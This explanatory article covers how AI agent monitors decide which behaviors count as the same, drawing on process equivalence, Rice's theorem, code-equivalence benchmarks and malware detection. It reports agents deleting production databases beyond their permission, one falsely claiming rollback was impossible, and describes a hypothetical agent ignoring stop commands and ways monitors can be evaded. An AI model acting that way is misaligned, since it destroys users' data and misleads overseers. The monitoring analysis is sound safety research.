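# Defining which behaviors count as the same in AI monitoring

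## What it means for a monitor to treat two behaviors as the same

AI monitoring is the practice of checking what an AI system does against a set of rules. A monitor may be a short program or a second AI model. It reads a record of what happened and returns a verdict, such as safe or unsafe, and in some deployments it can also block an action before it takes effect. Monitoring has become important with the spread of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. A run is one execution of an agent from start to finish, and a trace is its recorded sequence of events. Papers on AI agents often call a trace a trajectory.

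Two runs rarely produce identical traces, even when the agent does the same job both times. The agent may word its messages differently, take independent steps in another order, or check a result an extra time. A monitor would be useless if it reacted to every such difference, or if it treated copying a database the same as erasing it. Every monitor therefore uses some definition of which behaviors count as the same, even if its designers never wrote it down.

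### Five ways to get rid of a file

Suppose a company gives an agent access to a disk of customer records and keeps no backups. In five separate runs, the agent does something to one customer's file:

- (a) It deletes the file.
- (b) It moves the file to the trash and then empties the trash.
- (c) It overwrites the contents with zeros.
- (d) It moves the file to the trash and leaves it there.
- (e) It asks a manager for approval, receives it, and deletes the file.

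The policy "records must stay recoverable" requires that an employee be able to get the file back with the computer's ordinary tools. Only (d) complies, so under this policy (a), (b), (c) and (e) count as the same behavior and (d) counts as a different one. The manager's approval makes no difference, because an approved deletion still loses the record.

Under the policy "no deletion without approval", where a deletion is any act that puts the file beyond the reach of those ordinary tools, the groups become {a, b, c} and {d, e}. Run (e) has moved to the other group, although the run itself is unchanged. Whether two runs count as the same depends on the policy, and even on how a single word in it is read. A company that counted moving a file to the trash as deletion would get {a, b, c, d} and {e} instead.

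Both policies have real counterparts. In *Disposal and deletion*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organizations to get and log management approval before they delete records. The SEC, the US securities regulator, requires a broker-dealer's electronic system either to be able to re-create an original record after someone modifies or deletes it, or to use storage that nobody can rewrite.

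Some rules have the opposite effect. In its advice to small organizations on destroying documents, the ICO warns that deleted data should no longer be accessible, for example through the recycle bin, and suggests software that overwrites it. If this policy is read strictly, to mean that the data must be irretrievable, only (c) is acceptable. The manual for GNU's *shred*, a utility that overwrites files, explains why (a) fails. Ordinary removal destroys only the file's directory entry, so recovery tools can sometimes rebuild the contents until something else takes up the space. Even (c) may fail, because many modern file systems do not overwrite data in place, and some solid-state drives may not physically clear a block when the new contents are all zeros.

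The five runs cover only three of the four possible combinations of verdicts under the first two policies. A real incident provides the fourth. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, then recovered the data manually. The run broke the approval policy but, judged by its outcome, complied with the recoverability policy. The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, so a monitor that relied on the agent's account would have recorded the data as lost.

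### Equivalence relations, fine and coarse

Mathematicians call a rule for which runs count as the same an equivalence relation if it is reflexive (every run counts as the same as itself), symmetric (if a counts as the same as b, then b counts as the same as a) and transitive (if a counts as the same as b, and b as c, then a counts as the same as c). These properties guarantee that the rule sorts runs into groups, called equivalence classes, with every run in exactly one group. "Gets the same verdict under this policy" is always an equivalence relation, but "uses almost the same words" may not be transitive, because small differences add up. The same problem arises when researchers group a language model's answers by meaning.

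There are 52 ways to sort five runs into classes, ranging from putting each run in its own class to putting all five in one. One relation is finer than another, and the other is coarser, if each class of the first fits inside a class of the second. Neither of the first two policies is finer than the other, because recoverability separates (d) from (e), which the approval policy groups together, while the approval policy separates (a) from (e), which recoverability groups together. A company that wants to enforce both needs a monitor that can distinguish {a, b, c}, {d} and {e}. If it adds the rule that data must be irretrievable, perhaps for a different kind of record, the monitor must also separate (c), leaving only (a) and (b) together.

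Under a given policy, a difference between two behaviors is a surface variation if it should not change the verdict and a functional change if it can. Emptying the trash instead of deleting directly is a surface variation under all three policies. The manager's approval is a surface variation under the recoverability policy but a functional change under the approval policy, so no single list of harmless differences works for every policy.

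### What the monitor receives

So far the grouping has come from the policy. A second grouping comes from the monitor's equipment, because a monitor almost never receives everything that happened. The observation function, written obs below, maps what happened to what the monitor receives.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking programs while they run, defines an event as the set of facts that hold at one step. The observation function keeps only the facts on an observer's list. Suppose the list contains the facts p and r but not e, which stands for "an error occurred". A run that goes p, then p together with e, then p again looks to this observer like a run of three plain p's. Bollig defines two runs as indistinguishable when their observations match, and this too is an equivalence relation.

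An exact monitor, one that always gives the right answer, is possible only if the two groupings fit together. Let H be the set of traces that can occur in a deployment, and let b(t) be the correct answer for the trace t under the policy. The condition is that, for any two traces t and t′ in H,

obs(t) = obs(t′) implies b(t) = b(t′).

In words, any two runs that look the same to the monitor must deserve the same answer. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states the condition in this form while presenting a monitoring system for AI agents, and proves that it is both necessary and sufficient. The proof takes two lines:

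1. If some function g turns every observation into the correct answer, so that b(t) = g(obs(t)), then equal observations produce equal answers.
2. If equal observations always call for equal answers, define g(v) as b(t) for any trace t in H with obs(t) = v; it makes no difference which such trace one picks.

The monitor's grouping must be at least as fine as the policy's. The result guarantees that a suitable g exists, but not that anyone can find or compute it.

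Two simple monitors illustrate the condition on the five runs. The first receives the names of the commands the agent issued. On a Unix-like system, rm removes a file, mv moves it, and dd can overwrite it. The second receives only a list of the file names in the customer folder after the run.

| Run | Records must stay recoverable | No deletion without approval | Command names | Customer folder afterwards |
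|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) delete | violation | violation | rm | file missing |
| (b) trash, then empty trash | violation | violation | mv, rm | file missing |
| (c) overwrite with zeros | violation | violation | dd | file present |
| (d) trash only | acceptable | acceptable | mv | file missing |
| (e) delete after approval | violation | acceptable | rm | file missing |

The command names are identical for (a) and (e) and different for the other three. Under the recoverability policy, (a) and (e) are both violations, so the condition holds, and the rule "flag everything except a lone mv" classifies all five runs correctly. Under the approval policy, (a) and (e) need different verdicts, which no monitor that receives only command names can give.

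Even the success is fragile, because it depends on H. Add a sixth run in which the agent deletes a scratch file of its own, and rm now stands both for a lost record and for harmless tidying. Something similar happened at the hosting company Railway in April 2026, when an AI agent found an access token on a customer's machine and used it to call a command named volumeDelete on a production database. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, explains that the call took effect at once, with no undo, when it came through the programming interface. The same deletion in Railway's dashboard stayed reversible for 48 hours. One name covered two behaviors. Railway then changed the interface so that every deletion waits 48 hours, and from then on the same call deserved a different verdict under a recoverability policy, with no change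 in the agent or the policy. (Railway's staff did get the customer's data back, which raises the further question of whose ability to recover a record counts.)

The folder listing does worse, failing under both policies because it puts (a), (b), (d) and (e) in one class. Extending the listing to the trash folder separates (d) from the rest, which is enough for recoverability on these five runs. But if H also contained a run in which the agent leaves the file alone, the extended listing could not distinguish that run from (c). The file's name appears in the customer folder after both runs, although its contents are gone after (c).

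Bollig gives two examples that isolate this dependence on H. In both, a machine emits p at every step, a hidden error may occur, and the observer and observation function are the same. In the first, every error leads two steps later to a signal r that never appears otherwise, so the observer learns of every error after two steps. In the second, the machine keeps emitting p after an error, so the observer never learns of it. Bollig adds a third version in which r always follows an error but may take arbitrarily long. That would help someone who investigates incidents afterwards, but it is little help to a monitor that has to stop a deletion in time.

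Neither the command names nor the listing shows whether the manager gave approval, so checking the approval policy requires adding that information to what the monitor sees. The monitor does not need the manager's credentials. Ferrando points out that a yes-or-no field from a trusted check can be enough if it stays attached to the right task; otherwise, approval for one file can be mistaken for approval for another. The agent's own claim that it has approval is not evidence of approval.

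### Two ways to go wrong

A view that is too coarse forces errors. The monitor with the customer-folder listing has to give the same verdict to (a), (b), (d) and (e). Only (d) is acceptable under the recoverability policy, so flagging all four produces one false alarm, while passing them produces three misses, or unacceptable behaviors that get through. Better training or a more careful prompt cannot help the monitor separate (d) from the other three, because the listing doesn't contain the information that distinguishes them.

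The monitors in Bollig's notes return "true", "false" or "?", where "?" means that the observations so far fit both a run that satisfies the rule and one that breaks it. A monitor that reports to a human investigator can return "?" to report this uncertainty accurately, but a monitor that guards a delete command must eventually release or hold the command. Ferrando notes that rejecting ambiguous requests keeps the unsafe ones out but may also reject safe ones, and that the monitor still cannot tell the two apart.

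If the monitor instead receives the full trace, the condition holds trivially because no two different traces look alike. All the difficulty is then in g, the step from observation to verdict, where the monitor can still fail by giving different verdicts to behaviors that differ only superficially. It might flag (a) and pass (b), which all three policies treat the same, because it has seen many examples of rm on its own and few of emptying the trash.

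A good monitor is both invariant and sensitive. Invariance means giving the same verdict when only surface variation has changed, and sensitivity means giving a different verdict when a functional change calls for one. A change of verdict between two compared inputs is called a flip. A flip is a fault if the inputs differ only on the surface, and correct if a functional difference calls for it.

Current monitors vary widely in invariance. *ToolRosetta* (2026) rewrote agents' calls to software tools as Python code or shell commands and compared the verdicts of several guards (monitors that check such calls). On AgentDojo, a collection of agent safety tests, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash never flipped a verdict. TS-Guard, a specialized guard trained on calls in a different format, had a flip rate 15.6 percentage points higher under the shell form than under a placebo control.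 Its recall, the share of unsafe calls it caught, rose by 6.6 points, so it would seem to have improved if judged by recall alone. But its balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe calls, fell from 0.903 to 0.829, which implies that false alarms rose by roughly 20 points. Specialization does not seem to be the whole explanation, since StepGuard, a newer guard from the same group, stayed stable.

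A monitor can eliminate flips by flagging every run. It is then perfectly invariant and never misses a violation, but it is worthless because it also flags every acceptable run. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) made the same point about classifiers, programs that assign inputs such as images to categories. A classifier that gives every input the same output is perfectly robust by one common measure, because altering the input never changes the output. But it also misses every alteration that changes the right answer. The paper concluded that designers have to control accuracy, sensitivity and invariance together.

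An experiment in the same paper shows a milder form of the fault, much like that of a monitor missing some of the relevant information. The classifier had to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions, but it received only 490 of the coordinates. Changes to the other ten can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without altering the classifier's input. The classifier's accuracy under this sort of attack dropped as the experimenters allowed larger changes.

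Training a classifier to ignore irrelevant changes can also make it ignore relevant ones. Many researchers had trained image classifiers to ignore every change below a fixed size, assuming that such small changes never alter what a picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) showed that when this assumption is false, the training teaches the classifier to ignore some changes that matter. When human labelers supplied the correct answers, classifiers that had counted as robust had high error. In effect, the researchers had trained them on a relation that was too coarse for the task, because it treated some pictures as the same when their correct labels differed.

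A useful test therefore measures both sensitivity and invariance on the same monitor. *OwlSight* (2026) does this for a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text written before the answer. The user describes what the monitor should look for in what the paper calls a Factor. To test sensitivity, the experimenters kept the reasoning text fixed and replaced a Factor that applied to it with one that did not. The applicable Factor scored higher in 94 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the set of examples, and average scores for the wrong Factor were close to zero. To test invariance, they slightly reworded the Factor without changing its meaning, and the proportion of correctly ordered pairs changed by at most 0.030. Neither result would mean much without the other, since a monitor that always gave the same score would also pass the wording test. Both tests vary only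 the description of the behavior, so they do not show how OwlSight would respond if the model expressed the same reasoning in different words.

### When nobody has settled the correct answer

The condition takes b, the correct answer for every trace, as given. For files on a disk, a company can more or less write b down, although even there the trash folder caused an argument. For much of what AI systems now do, specifying b is the hard part. According to a July 2026 essay on a public science of model behavior, it is hard to write down what appropriate behavior would be in open-ended settings, such as a conversation with a vulnerable user about mental health, and even harder to decide reliably whether a particular action counts as an instance of a named behavior.

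According to the essay, people usually write a rubric that defines the behavior as objectively as possible, then have another AI system use it to judge the transcripts. Together, the rubric and the judge determine an equivalence relation, which usually nobody has inspected. The essay recommends building rubrics from concrete examples of what models do, because examples reveal exceptions that the rubric writers did not foresee. This helps with the traces already in H. But new models often behave in ways their predecessors did not, and each one can add traces that an old rubric doesn't clearly classify or for which an old view is no longer sufficient.

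If an agent encrypts the customer's file and throws away the key, it has issued no delete command and the file is still in its folder under its old name, but nobody can read it. Someone has to decide whether this counts as deletion. If the monitor receives only command names or a folder listing, its designer has in effect already decided that it doesn't, quite possibly without noticing.

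## Equivalence between programs and the role of the observer

Computer scientists needed definitions of sameness long before there were AI agents to monitor. When a compiler rewrites a program to make it faster, or an engineer swaps one component for another, someone has to know whether the result still does the same thing. Computer scientists have defined many equivalence relations for this purpose, which differ mainly in what an observer can see and do.

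### Two vending machines

The textbook example has two drinks machines. Machine A takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. Machine B settles the choice internally when the coin drops, so the customer finds that only one of the two buttons works. Suppose that each machine serves one drink and then stops. (Hurd, in *Bisimulation Games*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides, has the same pair, but with machines that start again after each drink.) In the usual notation, where a dot means "then" and a plus sign means "or", the machines are

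A = coin.(tea + coffee)

B = coin.tea + coin.coffee

A trace may end at any point in a run. Machine A can produce the empty trace ε (nobody has paid yet), a coin, a coin followed by tea, and a coin followed by coffee. Machine B can take the coin in two ways. One yields the traces "coin" and "coin, tea", and the other yields "coin" and "coin, coffee". So

traces(A) = traces(B) = {ε, coin, coin tea, coin coffee}.

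Two systems with the same set of traces are trace equivalent. A monitor that reads only finished logs cannot tell them apart, however many logs it collects, because each system can produce every log that the other can.

A customer would notice the difference, though. Someone who pays and presses the coffee button always gets coffee from A but sometimes gets nothing from B. The bisimulation game makes this precise. An attacker tries to show that two systems differ, and a defender tries to show that they match. In each round the attacker picks either system and makes a move in it, and the defender must make a move with the same label in the other. A player who cannot move loses, and the defender wins if the game never ends. On the vending machines it goes like this:

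1. The attacker inserts a coin into A, which now offers both drinks.
2. The defender has to insert a coin into B, and may choose which of B's two coin moves to make. One leaves B able to serve only tea, the other only coffee.
3. If B can serve only tea, the attacker takes coffee from A. If B can serve only coffee, the attacker takes tea from A.
4. B has no matching move, so the defender loses.

The attacker wins whatever the defender does. Two systems are bisimilar if and only if the defender has a winning strategy, so A and B are not bisimilar. Tribastone's *Formale Spezifikation und Verifikation* states this theorem for pairs of states. The underlying definition, given in the course slides *Semantics and Verification* (2005), uses a relation R between states. R is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates s and t and s can do an action a and become s′, t can also do a and become some t′ that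 R relates to s′, and the same holds with s and t exchanged.

The example carries over to agents. Suppose agent X obeys a stop command at any time after it starts. Agent Y does so in some runs, but in others it settles at the start that it will finish regardless:

X = start.(stop + finish)

Y = start.(stop + finish) + start.finish

If the logs record only successful stops, the two agents have identical traces. An operator can find the difference only by trying to stop Y while it runs or by adding refused commands to the log. This pair also shows why the attacker must be allowed to switch systems. The attacker starts Y in the way that allows only "finish", and the defender starts X. The attacker then switches to X and stops it, and the defender cannot match that move in Y. If the attacker had to stay in the same agent, the defender could always match the move.

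Interaction also has limits. One refused coffee proves that the machine is not A, but a served coffee does not rule out B, because B can serve coffee too. If B chose by a fair coin toss, the chance of ten coffees in a row would be 1 in 1,024, so repeated tests would soon expose it. However, the definition of B does not require it to choose by chance, and a machine that picked coffee whenever someone was testing for coffee would pass every time.

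### From coarse to fine

Rob van Glabbeek arranged these relations from coarse to fine in *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*. For a broad class of processes without hidden steps, only fifteen of them differ, and van Glabbeek motivates them with experiments in which someone pushes buttons on a machine. Trace equivalence is at the coarse end. In *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Process Semantics* (2013), its observer writes the name of each event in a notebook. Bisimulation is at the fine end. RWTH Aachen's *Properties of Strong Bisimulation* states the theorem that bisimilar processes are trace equivalent, and uses a lettered version of the vending machines to show that trace-equivalent processes need not be bisimilar.

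Four of the relations give these results for the machines and the agents:

| Relation | What the observer may use | Machines A and B | Agents X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace equivalence | the events of each run | same | same |
| Failures equivalence | the events, then a list of actions the system refuses | different | different |
| Simulation in both directions | the game, with the attacker confined to one system | different | same |
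| Bisimulation | the game, with the attacker free to switch | different | different |

The spectrum is not a single line. Failures equivalence and two-way simulation each separate some pairs that the other treats as the same.

The spectrum can also be described by the statements an observer may make about a system, as in *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once* (2021). For trace equivalence, the observer may say only that certain events can follow one another. For finer relations, the observer may also say that some action is now impossible, or that several continuations are all possible from the same point. For bisimulation, the observer may combine all these statements freely. The statement "after some coin, coffee is impossible" is true of B but not of A.

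Few monitors can do everything the bisimulation player can. To confirm that tea and coffee are both available from the same state, an observer has to try one, return to that state and try the other. Nobody can do this with a real vending machine that has already served the tea, but a developer can do it with a software agent by saving its state partway through a task and continuing from there several times, provided that the files and services the agent works with can also be restored.

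Contextual equivalence, also known as observational equivalence, treats the surrounding program as the observer. Two pieces of code are contextually equivalent if replacing one with the other never changes the observable result, whatever program surrounds them. Its place in the spectrum depends on which surrounding programs exist and what counts as observable. For example, suppose each vending machine is connected to an automatic customer who pays and accepts only coffee, and an onlooker can tell when a run has halted. Every run with A ends in coffee, but some runs with B halt after the coin, which exposes a difference that did not appear in the finished logs of the machines on their own. If the onlooker records only events and cannot tell a halt from a pause, no customer can expose this difference.

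### Repeated steps and random choices

Every relation in the table treats one extra recorded step as a difference. Strong bisimulation counts even silent steps, so when Tribastone's slides compare a coffee machine and its user with a specification, the specification includes two silent steps between "hello" and "drink". Hurd notes that players can instead agree to skip hidden steps. Similarly, stuttering equivalence treats two runs as equivalent if their sequences of states become identical once each block of consecutive repeats is reduced to a single entry.

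Consider an agent that submits a job and polls a status page until the job is done. The monitor records the job's state at the start and after each of the agent's steps:

Run 1: idle, pending, pending, done

Run 2: idle, pending, pending, pending, pending, pending, done

Both runs shrink to "idle, pending, done", so they are stuttering equivalent, even though the agent polled twice in run 1 and five times in run 2. For a policy about the order of state changes, such as "do not use the results before the job is done", the extra polls are surface variation and a monitor can safely discard them. It needs them to check policies that count steps. Run 1 satisfies "no more than three status requests per job" but run 2 violates it, and the reverse is true for "check the page at least three times". A monitor also cannot use collapsed traces to check a rule about the very next step, such as "after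 approval, deploy immediately", because they hide any steps in between that left the recorded state unchanged. Nor can it distinguish a slow job from one that has been stuck for hours if it looks only at collapsed traces.

Chance calls for a further change. Probabilistic bisimulation, which Kim Larsen and Arne Skou first described, requires the odds to match as well as the possible moves. An equivalence relation R on states qualifies if, whenever R relates s and t, then for every action a and every equivalence class C,

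P(s moves into C by a) = P(t moves into C by a).

This is too strict for anything that works by sampling. A machine that serves tea with probability 0.50 is not equivalent to one that does so with probability 0.51, or even 0.5000001. A language model's probabilities can shift by such amounts when the same model runs on different hardware. An observer also cannot establish exact equality from samples, since any finite number of them is compatible with slightly different odds. The observer needs about 27,000 coins to tell 0.50 from 0.51 with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction.

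Researchers therefore replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance, which is zero for equivalent behaviors and grows as they diverge. A common choice is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to the same event, which is 0.01 for the two machines. Matching within a tolerance is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.01, 0.50 matches 0.51 and 0.51 matches 0.52, but 0.50 does not match 0.52. Small distances also add up over a long run. On any single step, an agent that takes a forbidden action with probability 0.001 per step is within 0.001 of a perfectly safe agent, but over 100 steps it has a 9.5 percent chance of taking the action at least once. Anyone who compares models by statistical tests on their outputs has to account for this when choosing a tolerance.

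### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even after someone has chosen a relation, there is a limit on what they can compute. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what programs do. Let φᵢ be the function that program i computes, undefined wherever the program runs forever, and let Q be a property that some computable functions have and others lack. Then no algorithm can correctly determine, for every i, whether φᵢ has Q. The theorem applies only to properties of behavior, so two programs that behave identically must either both have the property or both lack it. It does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the letters "rm", which a text editor can check.

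The proof reduces the problem to one that Alan Turing had already shown to be unsolvable in 1936, namely deciding for every program p and input x whether p ever halts on x. Take the behavior "deletes the customer's file", and count a program's effects on the disk as part of what it computes. Suppose that someone had a checker that always answered correctly. Given any p and x, write a new program q that does two things:

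1. It simulates p on x, without access to the real disk.
2. When the simulation ends, it deletes the customer's file.

q reaches its second step and deletes the file only if p halts on x. We can write q without knowing whether p halts, so running the checker on q would tell us, which is impossible to do for every p and x. The same argument works for another behavior if the second step is a program that has that behavior. If a program that runs forever and does nothing already has the behavior, as with "never deletes the file", the argument applies to the opposite behavior instead.

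The theorem rules out a procedure that always answers, is always right and works for every program. It does not rule out a procedure that lacks one of these properties, and it does not apply to questions such as "does this program delete the file within its first thousand steps on this input?", which anyone can settle by running the program in a sandbox.

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), an author at the company Mashin, uses the theorem to argue against most current ways of controlling AI agents. The paper treats an agent's program as a function from inputs to outputs and lists of effects, such as database writes and calls to other software. Whether those effects comply with a policy is then a property of the function, and it is nontrivial unless the policy allows everything or forbids everything. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can sort all programs into compliant and noncompliant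 ones. McCann concludes that static analysis, runtime monitors and content filters all face a gap that better engineering can narrow but not close. The paper proposes an architecture in which programs can only describe the effects they want, as structured requests, and a single gate checks each request before carrying it out. Whether a request has the required permission is decidable because the request is a piece of data.

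The first half of this is correct, because nobody can build a general procedure that reads an agent's code and certifies that it will never break a given rule. But the same conclusion does not follow for monitors and filters, because a monitor judges a finite trace rather than all the runs a program could have. For example, a monitor can read a trace from start to end and decide whether it contains a deletion without an earlier approval. McCann acknowledges that content filters avoid Rice's theorem by checking outputs one at a time, but objects that nobody can formally specify "harmful" for natural language. That is a serious difficulty, but it lies in specifying the correct answer and would remain even if every property of programs were decidable.

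McCann argues that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. A monitor placed between the agent and its tools does not have to predict that action, because it receives the request before the action is carried out. McCann calls a monitor that can block actions a governance boundary and no longer a monitor. The disagreement is then largely about terminology, since others would call McCann's gate a blocking monitor. The gate's permission check is also rather coarse. When the agent at Railway deleted a production database, it used a valid access token, so a gate that checked only permissions would have allowed the call. McCann accepts that such an architecture faithfully enforces a bad policy.

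Rice's theorem does apply when the action under review is itself a program. If an agent writes a script and asks to run it, determining in advance everything the script might do is the general problem. The usual response is to let the checker return "unknown". McCann says that approximations must produce misses, false alarms or both, but a checker with this third answer can avoid both by leaving some programs undecided. Blocking those programs brings back false alarms, but running the script in a sandbox means the monitor only has to judge a finite trace again. McCann also grants that the problem can become decidable if agents may write only in a restricted language. A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve, though. By McCann's formula, five tools with ten possible settings each give an agent 10¹⁰⁰ combinations over twenty steps.

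McCann has a better argument against monitors, which does not rely on Rice's theorem. If a monitor covers 99 percent of the ways an agent can act on the world, then over 100 independent actions there is a 63 percent chance that at least one goes unobserved. The figure is only illustrative, because an agent uses the same few tools repeatedly and so its actions are not independent. But in this argument the weakness lies in the observation function, which a designer can improve.

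### Language models as judges of equivalence

Rice's theorem also means that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Language models offer another kind of approximation. They produce an answer for any pair, but it is sometimes wrong. Researchers measure the error rate by testing the models on pairs constructed to be equivalent or different.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, built 2,400 pairs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs. Guessing scores 50 percent. They gave the models a definition of equivalence with each question, and the definition changed with the category:

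| Category | What counts as the same | Best accuracy of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| C programs with code removed | same internal state at all matching points | 68.8% |
| GPU programs, rescheduled | same mathematical output, ignoring rounding | 62.3% |
| Assembly code, optimized | same values in the specified output registers | 84.5% |
| Contest solutions, different algorithms | same output on every valid input | 84.2% |
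| Contest solutions, variables renamed | same output on every valid input | 91.5% |
| Contest solutions, both changes | same output on every valid input | 83.2% |

Different definitions of equivalence can label the same pair of programs differently. One pair of C programs differs only in whether a variable gets the value 1. Neither program prints anything and both return 0, so an observer who sees only the outputs would call them the same, but Li and colleagues label them inequivalent because the internal state differs. The assembly category contains an example of a checker that may answer "unknown". A pair counts as equivalent if a formal verifier proves equivalence and as inequivalent if a test exposes a difference, so a pair with neither result would get no label.

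OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall score, 78.0 percent. In a later version of the benchmark, which tested 19 models, the best results in the two hardest categories rose to 63.8 and 76.2 percent. Most errors on GPU programs were equivalent pairs judged inequivalent. On these programs, o3-mini recognized only 27.5 percent of the equivalent pairs but 90.5 percent of the inequivalent ones. As a monitor, it would raise an alarm whenever code looked different enough, and it could also miss changes that looked small. Removing either of two synchronization commands from a program lets parallel threads overwrite each other's data, but when the researchers did this, o3-mini called the broken version equivalent to the original.

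Models score much higher on later benchmarks that test small edits to a single program. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun et al., 2026) makes one to five changes to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable, inserting unused code or swapping "and" with "or". On 4,500 pairs, Qwen3-235B judged equivalence correctly 99.69 percent of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 98.16 percent. The benchmark labels a pair equivalent if the edits were designed to preserve behavior and the tests still pass, which is weaker than a proof. When the programs differed in behavior, the models also had to name the edit responsible, an ability that a monitor needs if it has to explain its alarms. Mistral-Small-24B judged equivalence correctly 94.71 percent of the time but identified the responsible edit for only 54.44 percent of the pairs, while GPT-OSS-120B identified it for 97.07 percent. No model could reliably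 reconstruct the whole sequence of edits (the best got 39.27 percent), but a monitor doesn't need to, since most of the sequence is surface variation.

Written reasoning raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-235B named the responsible edit from 43.51 percent to 93.51 percent. The weakest model, GPT-4.1-nano, accepted only 11.64 percent of the equivalent pairs, so its overall score of 55.49 percent came mostly from answering "no".

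Equivalence is harder to judge between programs that different people wrote to solve the same problem. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) used contest solutions in C++, Java and Python, treating two that passed all tests as equivalent and a passing one and a failing one as inequivalent. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the nine models run on the full set, scored 80 percent on pairs of correct Python solutions, though it had scored 97 percent on small synthetic edits. From the easiest contest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it accepted fell from 83.0 to 54.2 percent and the share of inequivalent pairs it accepted rose from 5.5 to 33.3 percent, so it became both less invariant and less sensitive. It also gave different answers to the same question across three attempts in 18 percent of 900 cases.

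Sun and colleagues then gave 81 pairs that o4-mini repeatedly got wrong to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both newer models solved 19 of them, and all three models failed on 24. Because the pairs were chosen for o4-mini's failures, these figures are weak evidence of the newer models' overall accuracy. Some of the shared failures may be due to faulty labels, since the researchers traced 17 of the 72 errors they examined in detail to problems with the benchmark's labels.

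An average can hide this difference between edited copies and independent solutions. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5.1 on pairs of contest programs before and after making small edits, some of which introduced bugs. Its unweighted accuracy rose from 84.7 to 89.5 percent after the edits. But GPT-5.1 had called nearly half of the independently written, equivalent pairs different before they were edited. When an edit broke one program in such a pair, "different" became the correct answer, which GPT-5.1 might have given anyway. With equivalent and inequivalent pairs weighted equally, its accuracy fell slightly, to 83.9 percent. Oza and colleagues also read the reasoning that models gave for such pairs, and found that in many correct answers the models had relied on the choice of algorithm and missed the actual bug.

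None of these scores come from the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that training on equivalence questions produced clear gains on some EquiBench categories and negligible gains on others. It attributes the weak results partly to a mismatch between definitions of equivalence, so a model that has learned one definition has not necessarily learned another. The benchmarks use edits that researchers picked at random or differences that arose between honest programmers, whereas a malware writer can keep renaming, padding and reordering code until a detector gives the wrong verdict.

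## A malware detector that matches effects instead of code

In the early 2000s, makers of virus scanners had to decide on a large scale which programs counted as the same. A typical scanner held a list of signatures, short patterns of bytes or instructions that analysts had copied from known malware (software written to do harm), and reported a file as infected if it contained one of them. This definition of sameness is very fine, so small changes to the code could make a program count as different. A malware writer could rename the registers (the processor's small internal storage slots), shuffle pieces of code and link them with jumps, or insert instructions that had no effect. The program still did the same damage, but the scanner no longer recognized it because the pattern was gone from the file.

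Someone then had to write another signature, and new variants were arriving faster every year. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005) cited the security company Symantec's counts of new viruses and worms, which rose from 445 in the first half of 2002 to 7,360 in the second half of 2004. The paper proposed a detector that could recognize many variants from one description of what they do.

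### Matching a template

Many viruses of the period kept most of their code encrypted, with a different key in each copy. A short unencrypted routine decrypted the rest, wrote the result to another part of memory and jumped there. The encrypted bytes made a poor signature because they differed between copies, but every copy needed some version of the routine.

The 2005 detector describes such a routine with a template, which is a short program with blanks. A symbolic variable, such as A or B below, can stand for any register or memory location. A symbolic constant can stand for any fixed number, and f for any operation on a value. The table shows a small program next to the template for a decryption loop. (The operation "xor" combines the bits of two numbers, and applying it twice with the same key restores the original.)

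| Line | Program under test | Template instruction it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 := 4000 | A := source address |
| 2 | r2 := 5000 | B := target address |
| 3 | if r1 = 4100, go to line 10 | test a condition on A |
| 4 | r1 := r1 − 3 | none |
| 5 | r1 := r1 + 3 | none |
| 6 | memory[r2] := memory[r1] xor 90 | memory[B] := f(memory[A]) |
| 7 | r1 := r1 + 1 | A := A + c |
| 8 | r2 := r2 + 1 | B := B + d |
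| 9 | go to line 3 | none |
| 10 | jump to 5000 | jump to target address |

The detector handles this program in three steps:

1. It builds a control-flow graph, a map of which instruction can follow which. The order in which the instructions are stored in the file no longer matters.
2. It looks for a program instruction to match each template instruction. The two must have the same main operation, such as an addition, and the match fills in the blanks. Here A becomes r1, B becomes r2, f becomes "xor 90", and c and d both become 1.
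3. It checks that values survive between the matched instructions. Line 3 tests r1 and line 6 uses it as an address, but lines 4 and 5 come in between. They subtract 3 from r1 and add it back, so the match stands.

If line 5 added 4 instead, line 6 would read from a different address than the one line 3 had tested, and the detector would reject the match. In general, let ψ be the code between two matched instructions, X the register that holds a template variable's value before ψ, and Y the register from which the program reads that value afterward. The detector requires that

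value of X before ψ = value of Y after ψ

whatever the memory contained at the start. X and Y may be different registers, so the program may copy the value elsewhere along the way.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can do this check correctly for all code. The prototype therefore tried a list of known do-nothing sequences first and used slower tools, such as theorem provers, when the list was not enough.

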